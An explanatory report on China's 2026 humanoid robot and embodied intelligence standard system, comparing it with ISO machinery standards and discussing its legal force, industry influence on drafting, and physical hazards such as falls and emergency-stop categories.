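# Safety and human-robot interaction requirements in China's 2026 humanoid robot standards

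## How robot safety standards work in China and internationally

China is writing technical standards specifically for humanoid robots, which have a human-like form and abilities and move on legs or wheels. The plan for these standards is the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition), or "the February system" for short. "Embodied intelligence", or embodied AI, is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. MIIT/TC8, a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), released the plan in Beijing on 28 February 2026, according to *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization.

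The requirements are appearing in later documents. China approved six recommended national standards in October 2026, and in December MIIT proposed several mandatory ones. Meanwhile, the number of humanoids is growing. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that MIIT counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models by July 2026, over half of the world total, and that a government initiative aims at the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand.

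### Standards and standard systems

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical dictionary, defines a technical standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A standard for robot arms might set the maximum force with which an arm may press on a person and how to measure it. A laboratory can then test an arm and report whether it passes.

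A standard system is a plan that sorts the standards a field needs into categories. A typical example is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT and three other agencies wrote for the AI industry. The guidelines divide AI standards into seven parts, with embodied AI under key technologies and intelligent robots under products and services. They describe what the standards in each part should cover and set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, but they contain no pass/fail tests for robots.

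The February system and a separate draft guideline are both plans of this kind. MIIT opened the draft for comment in August 2026, and it calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua. A headline that China "has standards" for a danger may therefore mean only that a plan includes a heading for it.

### The types of Chinese standard

The current version of China's Standardization Law, which took effect in January 2018, classifies standards by issuer and legal force. The table follows the English translation in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017).

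| Type | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body that it authorizes; the responsible ministry proposes the standard and organizes the drafting | Firms may not make, sell, import or supply products that fail it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardization authority | Voluntary; the state encourages its use |
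| Industry standard | The ministry in charge of the sector | Voluntary |
| Association standard | Societies, chambers of commerce and industry alliances | Voluntary; members may agree among themselves to apply it |

Local governments and individual companies can also write standards. None of these voluntary standards may set technical requirements lower than those of the mandatory national standards.

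The 2022 rules for national standards (*国家标准管理办法*) from China's market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, also provide for GB/Z documents, which give guidance on technology that is still developing. SESEC labels eight embodied AI projects simply "GB", which could lead readers to think they are binding, but their project numbers contain a Z, which marks them as guidance documents.

The state reserves mandatory standards for a few purposes, chiefly health, safety, national security and the environment. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, argue that these standards contain technical requirements, not legal rights or duties, and get their legal force from the statutes behind them. The regulator's measures on mandatory standards, 国家市场监督管理总局's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), fit this view because they require each standard to have a named supervising department with power under existing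 law or regulations to deal with violations.

On 2 December 2026, MIIT announced that it would take comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin work on a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots and eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). If the standardization authority approves the projects, the 2022 rules normally give drafters up to 24 months from approval to submit a final text, with a possible extension of up to 12 months. Drafters must also publish a draft for comment, normally for at least 60 days, and notify it abroad under World Trade Organization rules. A standard approved as a project in early 2027 might therefore not become binding until 2029, though drafters can finish sooner. The normal limit for recommended standards is 18 months.

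### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A law may require firms to comply with a national standard even if the standard is labelled GB/T, which marks it as recommended. Li and Cui (2026), in *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, give the example of Article 13 of the Product Quality Law, which requires industrial products that may endanger people or property to meet the national and industry standards that protect health and safety. Industry standards are always voluntary under the Standardization Law, so Article 13 appears to make some voluntary standards compulsory. It is less clear which ones, because Chinese laws usually refer to "national standards" in a field without listing them. Li and Cui, who work at the China National Institute of Standardization, complain that this leaves firms unsure which standards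 apply. They also advise lawmakers to cite mandatory standards wherever compliance is to be the only lawful route, because recommended standards are not written to be compulsory.

A company can also bind itself. Chinese firms must disclose the standards they follow, and a firm whose product falls short of the standard it disclosed is liable under civil law. (Failing a mandatory standard is more serious: it can bring administrative penalties, a mark on the firm's credit record and, in grave cases, prosecution.)

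Buyers can also require compliance with recommended standards. The 2022 rules encourage the use of these standards in government procurement, infrastructure and basic public services. If a public hospital requires a GB/T standard in a tender, a robot maker has to meet it to win the contract. Similarly, a maker that needs a certificate has to pass the tests in whatever standard the certifier applies. The industry is young and sells heavily to public bodies, so procurement and certification could matter well before any mandatory standard takes effect.

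### Hazard, risk and the order of protective measures

Robot safety standards usually use a method that machinery engineers share. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, set out this method in ISO 12100.

Suppose a robot arm places parts on a bench beside a steel post, and once in each cycle it swings close enough to the post to trap a hand. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is the closing gap between the arm and the post, and it exists even when the room is empty. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The designer first judges severity, such as whether the arm would bruise a hand or break it. Fabrico's *Machinery Risk Assessment*, a vendor's guide to the method, gives three inputs for probability: how often and how long a hand is in the gap, how likely the dangerous movement is, and whether the person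 could avoid or limit the harm. A slower arm leaves more time to pull away, even if it is just as strong as a fast one.

In a risk assessment, the designer sets the limits of the machine and its use, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides whether it needs reducing. The assessment has to cover the machine's whole life, not just normal production, because the worker most likely to lose a finger may be the one who reaches in to clear a jam. Two competent engineers may still score the same hazard differently. In its guidance on assessment methods, BIS, India's national standards body, gives more weight to a disciplined process than to a precise result.

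Where the risk is too high, the designer takes measures in a fixed order:

1. Design the hazard out. Move the post, so that the gap never becomes narrow enough to trap a hand, or use a motor too weak to injure anyone.
2. Add protection. Put up a fence, or fit a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when a hand interrupts one.
3. Warn people about the risk that remains, through labels, signals and the manual.

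The order reflects how much can go wrong with each measure. A wide gap stays wide, but a light curtain can break, and a label protects only people who read and follow it. The designer assesses the machine again after each measure, because a new fence, for example, can create a trapping point.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly, including when one of its parts fails. The light curtain is an example, since it protects the hand only if the sensor detects the broken beam, the controller reacts and the brake holds. A designer therefore has to plan for a sensor that fails without anyone noticing, often by using a circuit that checks itself and stops the arm when it finds a fault. A plain steel fence involves no functional safety because it has no control system.

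### The international standards

International machinery standards come in three levels. Type A standards set out general principles for all machines, type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C standards cover a particular kind of machine. If a type C standard conflicts with a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

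**ISO 12100** is the type A standard that contains the method above. It covers all machinery, including robots. The current edition dates from 2010, and iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* lists a draft revision from 2025.

**ISO 13849-1**, a type B standard last revised in 2023, covers the safety-related parts of control systems in any machine. It grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a to e.

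**ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025** are the type C standards for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into working installations. Part 1 excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that deal with the public. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also excludes applications on mobile platforms.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set limits on force, pressure and speed where people and industrial robots work together. ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes much of its content.

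**ISO 13482** covers robots outside industry and medicine. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots. Its successor widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, and takes account of physical contact between robots and people. In June 2026, ISO listed the successor as a final draft at stage 50.00, ready for the formal vote, and the 2014 edition was still in force.

**ISO 25785-1** is the project most relevant to walking humanoids. It would cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026 it was at ISO stage 30.20, with a committee draft out for consultation among committee members. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta,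 a component maker that takes part in the working group. On that schedule, the standard would be published in mid-2028.

ISO standards are voluntary, but like Chinese recommended standards, they gain force when a law, a contract or a certifier relies on them. They also influence how Chinese standards are drafted. Under the 2020 measures, drafters of mandatory standards are to adopt international standards in light of national conditions. The 2022 rules require drafters to compare their text with foreign and international equivalents and to explain any decision not to adopt an international standard.

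### Why a walking humanoid fits none of them neatly

A walking humanoid combines features that these standards treat separately. It has arms like an industrial robot and travels like a driverless truck. It is also actively balanced, meaning it stays upright only while its motors and controller keep working. Cutting the power, a natural way to make a fixed arm safe, can therefore make a humanoid fall on someone.

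*ISO/NP 25785-1*, the notice of the proposed standard from the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps in existing standards. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. When the proposal went out, factories were already using self-balancing industrial robots, but no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that work on humanoids was slow to adopt the key safety standards.

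ISO 25785-1 will close only part of the gap. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so the same humanoid would fall under ISO 13482 instead if it moved from a warehouse to a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, which would rule out a humanoid that a person steers remotely all the time. A planned Part 2 is meant to cover how to integrate robots safely into a particular workplace. Another ISO project, listed by Albania's standards body (DPS) as *ISO/WD 25874*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in January 2026.

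MIIT's August 2026 draft defines humanoids by their human-like form and capabilities and their ability to perform complex tasks autonomously. ISO sorts robots mainly by where they work and, in the new ISO 25785-1 project, by how they stay upright. A humanoid on a broad wheeled base that stands safely with the power off therefore meets the Chinese definition but falls outside ISO 25785-1, while a four-legged factory robot falls within ISO 25785-1 but is not a humanoid under the Chinese definition. No single ISO document corresponds to a Chinese humanoid standard, and the right comparison depends on the hazard and where the robot works.

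## What the February 2026 standard system contains and how binding it is

The February system sorts the standards needed for humanoids and embodied AI into six parts. It is only a plan, so any duties on robot makers must come from separate standards, some of which were under way before the plan existed.

No full text or framework diagram of the system appears to be public. The available information comes from short official summaries of the six parts and from interviews with members of MIIT/TC8, the committee behind it. The distinction between these sources matters most for safety, because the summaries contain about a sentence on it and most of the detail comes from the interviews.

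### The committee and its drafters

MIIT set up the committee in December 2025. It is responsible for industry standards, which are voluntary, according to Huanqiu's report on the founding meeting, *人形机器人产业迎利好*. The ministry's earlier plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, also refers only to industry standards. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reported that the committee would oversee national standards, which seems to overstate its powers, because it can do the research for a national standard but other bodies approve it.

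TechNode counted 65 proposed members, including executives from Huawei, ZTE and the carmaker XPeng and academics from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The chair is Xie Shaofeng of MIIT, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Liang Liang, a deputy chair and the secretary-general, is from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, the professional society that would host the secretariat under MIIT's plan.

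According to *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (Tang, 2026), 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users developed the standard system under the committee's direction. SESEC puts the number at more than 120.

MIIT's founding plan had five parts: common foundations, safety, complete robots and key technologies, components, and applications. By February 2026, AI had its own part, safety had become "safety and ethics", and the committee had added embodied intelligence to its name. Liang told the newspaper *Global Times* that humanoids are the benchmark product of embodied AI, so one system covers both (陈子帅, 2026, *加速技术迭代，筑牢安全底线*).

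Safety became a higher priority over the same period. The founding plan put perception, manipulation, component interfaces and simulation first, and left safety and ethics for preliminary research. When the committee started work, general safety rules were among the standards it planned to write first. In a March 2026 interview excerpted in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), Liang and Jiang Lei, another deputy chair, called safety standards the most pressing need.

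### The six parts

The descriptions in the table follow *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (夏子雅 and 胡亚利, 2026), the state broadcaster's report on the release. The examples come from later notices and project lists. The official summaries do not assign individual projects to parts, so they are matched here by subject.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common foundations | General standards and guidance for the whole field | A specification for managing a humanoid through its full life, which the committee was researching in early 2026 |
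| Brain-like intelligence and computing | The robot's "large and small brain", its data, and the training and deployment of its AI models | Humanoid training, one subject of the industry standards that MIIT issued in November 2026 |
| Limbs and components | Torso, arms, legs, feet and dexterous hands; modules for movement, sensing and communication | Key components, another subject of the November standards |
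| Complete robots and systems | Whole robots, system software, and the fit between hardware and software | General requirements for interconnection systems, proposed in June 2026 |
| Applications | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings | Requirements for humanoids in electricity substations, proposed in June 2026 |
| Safety and ethics | Safety and compliance through the whole life of the industry's products | Ethical design requirements, proposed as a mandatory standard in December 2026 |

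Chinese engineers use "large brain" for the software that perceives and plans, and "small brain", or cerebellum, for the software that controls movement. A robot uses its large brain to decide to pick up a cup and its small brain to keep its balance while it reaches.

The substation project shows what an application standard might contain. Wheeled and tracked robots already inspect substations but cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points, according to *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026). Walking humanoids could reach more of these points, but operators hesitate to use them, partly because no standard exists. The proposed text would define terms, set technical requirements under eight headings and cover managing the robots from start to finish. A narrower companion proposal for home-appliance factories mainly describes how to measure the quality of a humanoid's work.

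Safety requirements may appear outside the sixth part. Liang told *Global Times* that application standards would set out the functions, suitability and safety required in each setting. A rule about keeping a humanoid clear of live equipment could therefore appear in a substation standard, under "applications", and a battery rule under "components".

### The four layers of safety

The broadcaster summarized the safety and ethics part in one sentence, saying that these standards apply throughout the life cycle and keep technical progress safe and compliant. Liang gave *Global Times* a more useful description, in which the system builds safety in four layers: the physical body, network and data, intelligent behaviour, and ethical governance. Liang did not define the layers, but other statements by the committee and MIIT suggest what belongs in each.

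The **physical body** layer concerns harm from the machine itself, such as a crushed finger, a fall or a battery fire. In the March interview, Liang and Jiang asked for standards on battery management and hardware safety and reliability. ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, the international standards for industrial and service robots, mainly address such hazards.

A humanoid in a home carries cameras and microphones and may send what they record to a server. The two officials wanted cybersecurity and data security to have top priority alongside physical safety.

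**Intelligent behaviour.** This concerns what the robot chooses to do, which can be dangerous even when its joints are sound and its network is secure. For example, it might decide to carry a boiling pan past a toddler. Liang and Jiang wanted rules on when a robot may decide for itself and when a person should step in.

**Ethical governance.** Xinhua reports that MIIT's August draft guideline calls for standards on ethical constraints and on assessing humanoids' social impact. The December proposal on ethical design adds limits on emotional attachment, among other things.

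The layers overlap in practice. If an intruder takes control of a robot over the internet and walks it into someone, a fault in the network layer causes an injury in the physical one. A standard for either layer could miss this case if its drafters assumed the other standard would cover it. Liang does not explain how the committee will handle such cases.

The committee has since taken the idea further, presenting its progress on a framework for safety standards at a "standards week" from 14 to 17 July 2026. Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the secretariat, told 杨 (2026), a reporter for the trade newspaper *China Electronics News*, that the framework combines "active" and "passive" safety and covers research and development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement. Its aim is to make risks identifiable, keep behaviour within limits and make responsibility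 traceable, under governance that can last.

Yin did not define active and passive safety in the interview. Carmakers use "active" for systems that prevent a crash, such as automatic braking, and "passive" for those that reduce injury in a crash, such as airbags. On a humanoid, active safety would presumably include sensing a person and slowing down, and passive safety would include padding over a hard joint. Combining the two does not rank them, whereas ISO 12100 puts safe design ahead of added safeguards. If the Chinese standards treat a sensor as a full substitute for a softer or weaker arm, they will depart from that order, and people near the robot will depend more on the sensor working.

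Training is the least familiar stage on the list because machinery standards have traditionally covered machines that do not learn. A conventional robot arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, but a humanoid's behaviour may depend on the examples its AI model learned from, so training can introduce dangerous behaviour before the robot is first switched on. Standards for this stage would have to cover data and models, and the committee was planning a separate working group on data in July.

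Yin also listed steps intended to follow the framework, including mandatory "red line" standards, an accident database and a market access system based on built-in safety, which would make safety a condition of sale. The July framework is still research and sets no limits or tests.

### From the plan to actual requirements

By early December 2026 the Chinese authorities had produced, or proposed, seven sets of documents. Their legal force varies a great deal.

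| Date in 2026 | Document | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The February system | None | Released |
| 28 February | List of 52 standards | None | Released |
| June | Industry standards for substations, appliance factories, after-sales service and other subjects | Voluntary once issued | Proposed as projects |
| August | Draft guideline for a national standard system | None | Comments closed on 23 September |
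| October | Six recommended national standards | Voluntary | Approved; in force from 1 April 2027 |
| 16 November | Five industry standards | Voluntary | Issued |
| 2 December | Nine mandatory national standards | Binding once in force | Proposed as projects |

The committee published the list of 52 alongside the system. The list is a work programme, so a standard on it may be years from completion. At the same meeting, the committee launched two initiatives, one on identity management for humanoids and one on the safe development of the industry. Both were non-binding appeals for cooperation.

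MIIT's August draft would turn the committee's plan into ministry policy. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the same six areas and calls for writing the most urgent standards first. The draft sets a target of 100 key standards, though more than 100 humanoid standards were already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad. MIIT also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards, which may be harder to achieve. It is unclear whether the ministry has issued a final version since comments closed.

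The six October standards were already in development when the February system appeared. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced the series in April 2025, about ten months earlier. A different body, the National Technical Committee for Robot Standardization, led the work, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). The series consists of a general specification and standards on perception, decision-making, motion control, manipulation and simulation platforms. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the perception standard's number as GB/T 48317.2—2026.

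A month later, on 16 November, MIIT issued five industry standards that MIIT/TC8 manages, according to *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) from the financial news site 中金在线. They cover key components, humanoid training and the evaluation of intelligent capabilities. Safety is not among these subjects, although committee members gave it priority in March.

A separate project to write national guidance on grading embodied intelligence appears as cancelled in SESEC's list of related work. In its August draft, MIIT then called for a common method of grading what humanoids can do, and the November standards cover part of that subject. Even an agreed grade for ability would not establish whether a robot is safe. A robot that can fold laundry and climb stairs may deserve a high grade, but its strength and freedom of movement also give it more ways to hurt someone.

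The safety requirements are taking the slower, mandatory route. Yin said in August that the committee had begun research on several mandatory standards. On 2 December MIIT published 工信部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), its notice of nine proposed projects. Three titles are known:

- **Humanoid robots: electrical safety requirements.** This is the only title in the body of the notice.
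- **Humanoid robots: mechanical safety requirements.** 周 and 张 name it in their report but do not describe its scope.
- **Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements.** The scope that they report is wide. It runs from privacy and algorithms to human-robot interaction, fairness and the tracing of responsibility, and it covers developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

The other six titles are in an attachment to the notice, and it is unconfirmed whether all of them concern humanoids. Only three proposed mandatory standards are therefore confirmed to be for humanoids, and their completion dates are unconfirmed.

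None of the three standards whose titles are known deals mainly with intelligent behaviour, the one of Liang's four layers that includes when a robot must hand a decision to a person. The electrical and mechanical standards belong to the physical layer. The ethics standard covers the fourth layer and, through its privacy clauses, part of the second. Its section on algorithms might cover some intelligent behaviour, and so might one of the six other projects. Intelligent behaviour is also the hardest layer to turn into a pass/fail test, because a laboratory can measure an arm's force far more easily than an AI model's judgement.

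Companies have no draft limits to comment on yet. If the projects go ahead, the national standardization authority will put them into a formal plan. In one such plan for a neighbouring field, the authority ordered 29 mandatory standards, starting with one on the safety of AI agents, and told the responsible departments to organize the drafting, consultation and technical review (国家标准委, 2026). Humanoid makers would face a mandatory requirement only at the end of that process.

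### Writing standards for an immature product

One objection to the standard system is that it comes too early. Standards based on current humanoids could require future manufacturers to copy those designs, or to pass tests for faults that robots no longer have.

People in the industry supply much of the evidence for the worry. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, said at the February meeting that a humanoid product stays competitive for one to two years at most. Xiong Youjun, a deputy chair of the committee, said that many humanoids had only just left the laboratory and were still samples. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, likewise reports in *Embodied AI* that Chinese humanoids mostly do limited tasks in small trials and struggle with fine manipulation and multi-step work. It cites the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese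 factories are half as efficient as human workers.

The October standards took about 18 months to go from project approval to approval of the finished texts, and they take effect almost six months after that. By Zhao's estimate, a robot that was new when drafting began would be out of date by the time the standards applied.

Makers also do not yet know all the ways their products fail, so drafters cannot write tests for every fault. Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot company Robotera, told the February meeting about a batch in which several robots walked badly. After a long search, the company traced the problem to poorly applied glue in the motors. Chen added that some products work well at first and then develop problems that nobody expected.

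The committee's response is to write and revise standards quickly. Liang said that the system includes a fast track for urgent standards and a mechanism for updating it. Yin, who said the field changes monthly and sometimes weekly, wants standards research to take place as part of companies' product development, so that a standard is ready when mass production starts. The secretariat also plans to collect reports of problems from companies that apply the standards and to shorten the time between revisions.

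Delaying standards also causes problems. MERICS notes that developers find it hard to share training data because their hardware and software have so little in common. Suppliers that have to build a different joint for every customer cannot produce any of them cheaply. Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot and a deputy chair of the committee, studied a large number of industrial tasks and found that nearly 80% of those that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend heavily on touch. He sees the lack of a standard technical approach to touch sensors as the bottleneck.

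Peng's example could also support the critics. Engineers may disagree about touch sensors because nobody has made them agree, or because nobody yet knows which kind works best. If nobody knows, a standard that picked one approach would do the damage that critics fear.

The objection is fairly strong for components and interfaces, because a standard that specifies a connector or a type of sensor ties makers to a design and becomes a burden if a better one arrives. It is much weaker for physical safety, provided that the drafters write safety requirements as results to achieve. For example, a limit on how hard a robot may press on a person's hand leaves the design open, and it depends on what a hand can stand, which does not change with each new model. The February system sets neither component specifications nor physical safety limits.

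The committee's promise of quick updates is least convincing for mandatory standards. A ministry committee can revise a voluntary industry standard with relatively few people involved, but a mandatory standard has to go through the longer national procedure, and its revisions follow a similar one. If drafters put a detail that changes quickly into a mandatory standard, companies may have to follow it for years. Drafters could reduce that risk by keeping the mandatory text to basic limits and leaving test details to recommended standards, though makers can more easily avoid a recommended test.

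### Robot makers on the committee

The other objection is that people from the humanoid industry are helping to write the rules. Of the five deputy chairs on SESEC's member list, all but Liang work for companies in the humanoid business. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree, and Peng co-founded AgiBot. Jiang Lei comes from Humanoid Robots (Shanghai) Co. and Xiong Youjun from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, both of which develop humanoids with government backing.

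Firms also led the drafting of individual standards. 华凌 (2025), in *首批人形机器人技术国标立项*, reports that UBTech led the standard on manipulation and Xiong's centre led the one on motion control. A UBTech vice-president said that the market lacked technical standards for accepting and supervising humanoid products. That may well be true, but UBTech sells such products and led the drafting of a standard that buyers could use to judge them.

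Companies and local governments treat a place in the drafting as an advantage. Gasgoo's report on the October standards is largely about the role of Daimon Robotics, a touch-sensor maker, in drafting them. Anhui News urges the province's laboratories and firms to "seize the right to speak on standards". A firm that helps write a standard learns its contents early and can steer it towards methods it already uses. The danger for a safety standard is that manufacturers approve a limit every product on the market already meets, which would not make people near the robots any safer.

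Still, there are good reasons to include robot makers in writing standards. They know things that an official or an academic would not, such as how badly applied glue affects a robot's gait. Companies normally take part in other countries too. Novanta, for example, has a place in the ISO group on actively balanced robots. The founders do not run MIIT/TC8 alone, since an MIIT official chairs it, and research institutes and industrial users helped develop the February system.

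But those users are mostly businesses that buy robots. Published descriptions of the drafting mention research institutions, companies and industry users, but not consumer groups, trade unions or organizations for older people, whose members would live or work beside the machines. Yin's plan to move standards research into product development would give manufacturers even more influence. The secretariat says it aims to be an "industry service" organization, a role better suited to coordinating connectors than to setting safety limits.

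The law offers some protection against makers' influence where it matters most, because makers neither organize the drafting of a mandatory standard nor approve it, though the ministry will still need their data and advice. The drafts of the electrical and mechanical safety standards will be better evidence of that influence than the membership list. If the drafts include limits that some robots now on sale would fail, the makers will not have gotten everything they wanted.

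## Physical safety: falls, emergency stops, and mechanical and electrical hazards

A humanoid can injure someone by closing a joint on a finger, catching fire or falling over. China has proposed mandatory standards on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids, but it has not yet published draft limits for any of these hazards. Falls will probably be the hardest to regulate, because engineers normally make a machine safe by cutting its power, and a walking robot falls down without power.

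### What the proposed standards would have to cover

Neither the body of the December notice from 工信部 (MIIT) nor the report by 周 and 张 describes what the two standards would contain, so the table lists hazards that a designer following ISO 12100 would expect to find on a humanoid. MIIT may divide the subject differently.

| Hazard | How it arises on a humanoid | What a limit could measure |
|---|---|---|
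| Crushing and pinching | A gap closes at the elbow, knee, hip or hand | Width of the gap, closing force |
| Sharp edges | A bracket or thin cover concentrates the force of a bump | Radius of the edge |
| Battery fire | A fall or a faulty cell short-circuits the battery | Resistance to impact, crushing and overcharging |
| Charging | The robot docks with nobody watching, or a person touches the contacts | Cut-off after a fault, covers on live parts |
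| Heat | Motors inside the joints warm the outer shell | Surface temperature |
| Electric shock | Damaged insulation on a charger exposes mains voltage | Insulation, earthing, voltage on exposed parts |

For some rows, the drafters could borrow from general machinery standards. ISO 13854 sets minimum gaps to prevent crushing, 25 mm for a finger and 100 mm for a hand. A humanoid cannot always meet those figures, because a knee that bends far enough to squat almost closes the gap behind it. A Chinese standard would then need an alternative, such as a soft cover over the joint or a limit on the force with which the joint can close.

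The electrical and mechanical standards could also conflict. A battery's protection circuit normally disconnects the battery when it overheats or delivers too much current, which helps prevent a fire. On a walking humanoid, this also cuts the power that keeps the robot upright. A robot that passes a strict battery test could therefore fall on someone when the circuit works as required. The drafters could avoid this by requiring the battery to give an early warning, so that the robot can sit down before the circuit cuts the power.

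On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines that ask developers of intelligent robots to provide for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that a person can suspend, adjust or terminate the robot's operation (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). "Terminate" is less clear for a humanoid than for a robot arm, because a humanoid stopped halfway through a step could freeze, stand, sit down or go limp, and some of those responses would endanger the person who pressed the button.

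### Why cutting the power is dangerous

When a worker presses the emergency stop on an industrial arm, the motors lose power, brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays where it is, bolted to the floor. It needs no electricity or software to remain safe. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this a fail-passive machine and argue that the main safety standards for control systems are based on the assumption that machines have this property.

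An actively balanced robot needs power to stay upright. Even when it seems to be standing still, its controller keeps adjusting the ankles, knees and hips to hold its centre of mass over its feet. During a step, the centre of mass moves beyond the supporting foot, and the robot avoids a fall only by putting the other foot down in the right place. If the power goes at that moment, the joints go limp and the robot falls before it can place the foot. Locking the joints with brakes would not prevent the fall, because the robot would already be leaning too far to stand.

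One of the six recommended standards that China approved in October covers motion control. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing robotics centre that led the drafting, explains its figures in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a *Beijing Daily* interview. A robot must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. The standard also recommends that the controllers in the joints run on a cycle of 1 millisecond or less. According to E, a humanoid that updates fewer than 200 times a second can barely move, or moves awkwardly.

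These figures apply only while the controller is working, so a robot could meet all of them and still fall when its computer crashes or someone cuts its power.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping.

| Category | Definition | Effect on a fixed arm | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
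| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes hold the arm | The robot falls unless something supports it |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a stop, then lose power | The arm slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | The robot can finish its step, but it falls when the power goes unless it has already sat, knelt or lain down |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a stop and keep their power | The motors hold the arm in place | The robot can stop and remain standing while its controller works |

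ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. Stopping in place and remaining standing, which seems the most sensible response for a humanoid, is a category 2 stop. It can serve as an ordinary protective stop, the kind that a sensor triggers when someone comes too close, but not as an emergency stop.

The rule exists because a person presses an emergency stop when something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the controller itself. A category 2 stop would leave the motors powered, with that controller still running them. But a humanoid can fall when its motors lose power, so the rule also creates a danger.

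A category 1 stop can avoid a fall if the robot can lower itself into a posture that is stable without power. This takes time and clear floor space, and the robot depends on its controller until it is down. It also does little for someone whose hand is caught in the robot's elbow, because they need the force to stop immediately. A designer might handle that case by releasing the arms while the legs keep balancing, although a sudden change in the arms also disturbs the balance. An overhead frame or tether would make even a category 0 stop safe, but only where the robot can stay attached to one.

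### How hard a falling humanoid hits

A simple calculation shows why a fall matters even for a small robot. We assume a humanoid 1.3 m tall with a mass of 35 kg, roughly the size of the Unitree G1, a Chinese model that researchers often use. We model the robot as a uniform rod of length *L* and mass *m* that tips over from upright, pivoting at the foot without slipping.

The centre of mass starts at half the robot's height and ends at floor level. The fall therefore releases

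*E* = *mgL*/2 = 35 × 9.81 × 0.65 ≈ 223 joules,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In this model, all of that energy goes into rotation. A rod turning about its end has a moment of inertia of *mL*²/3, so

½ (*mL*²/3) ω² = *mgL*/2, which gives ω = √(3*g*/*L*).

The head is a distance *L* from the pivot, so it reaches the floor at

*v* = ω*L* = √(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 metres per second.

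If the falling robot is modelled as a rigid rod, its head hits the ground at about 22 km/h, compared with about 18 km/h (5.1 m/s) for an object dropped from the same height. The head moves faster because the rod is rigid, so part of the energy that the lower sections lose goes into the top. At impact, the whole robot carries about as much energy as a 12 kg weight moving at the speed of the head.

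A falling robot could hit a person before it reaches the floor. When it has tipped 45 degrees, its head is 0.92 m above the ground, about the height of a small child, and moving at 3.3 m/s. A larger robot, 1.7 m tall and weighing 70 kg, would hit the floor at 7.1 m/s and release 584 joules, over two and a half times as much energy as the smaller one.

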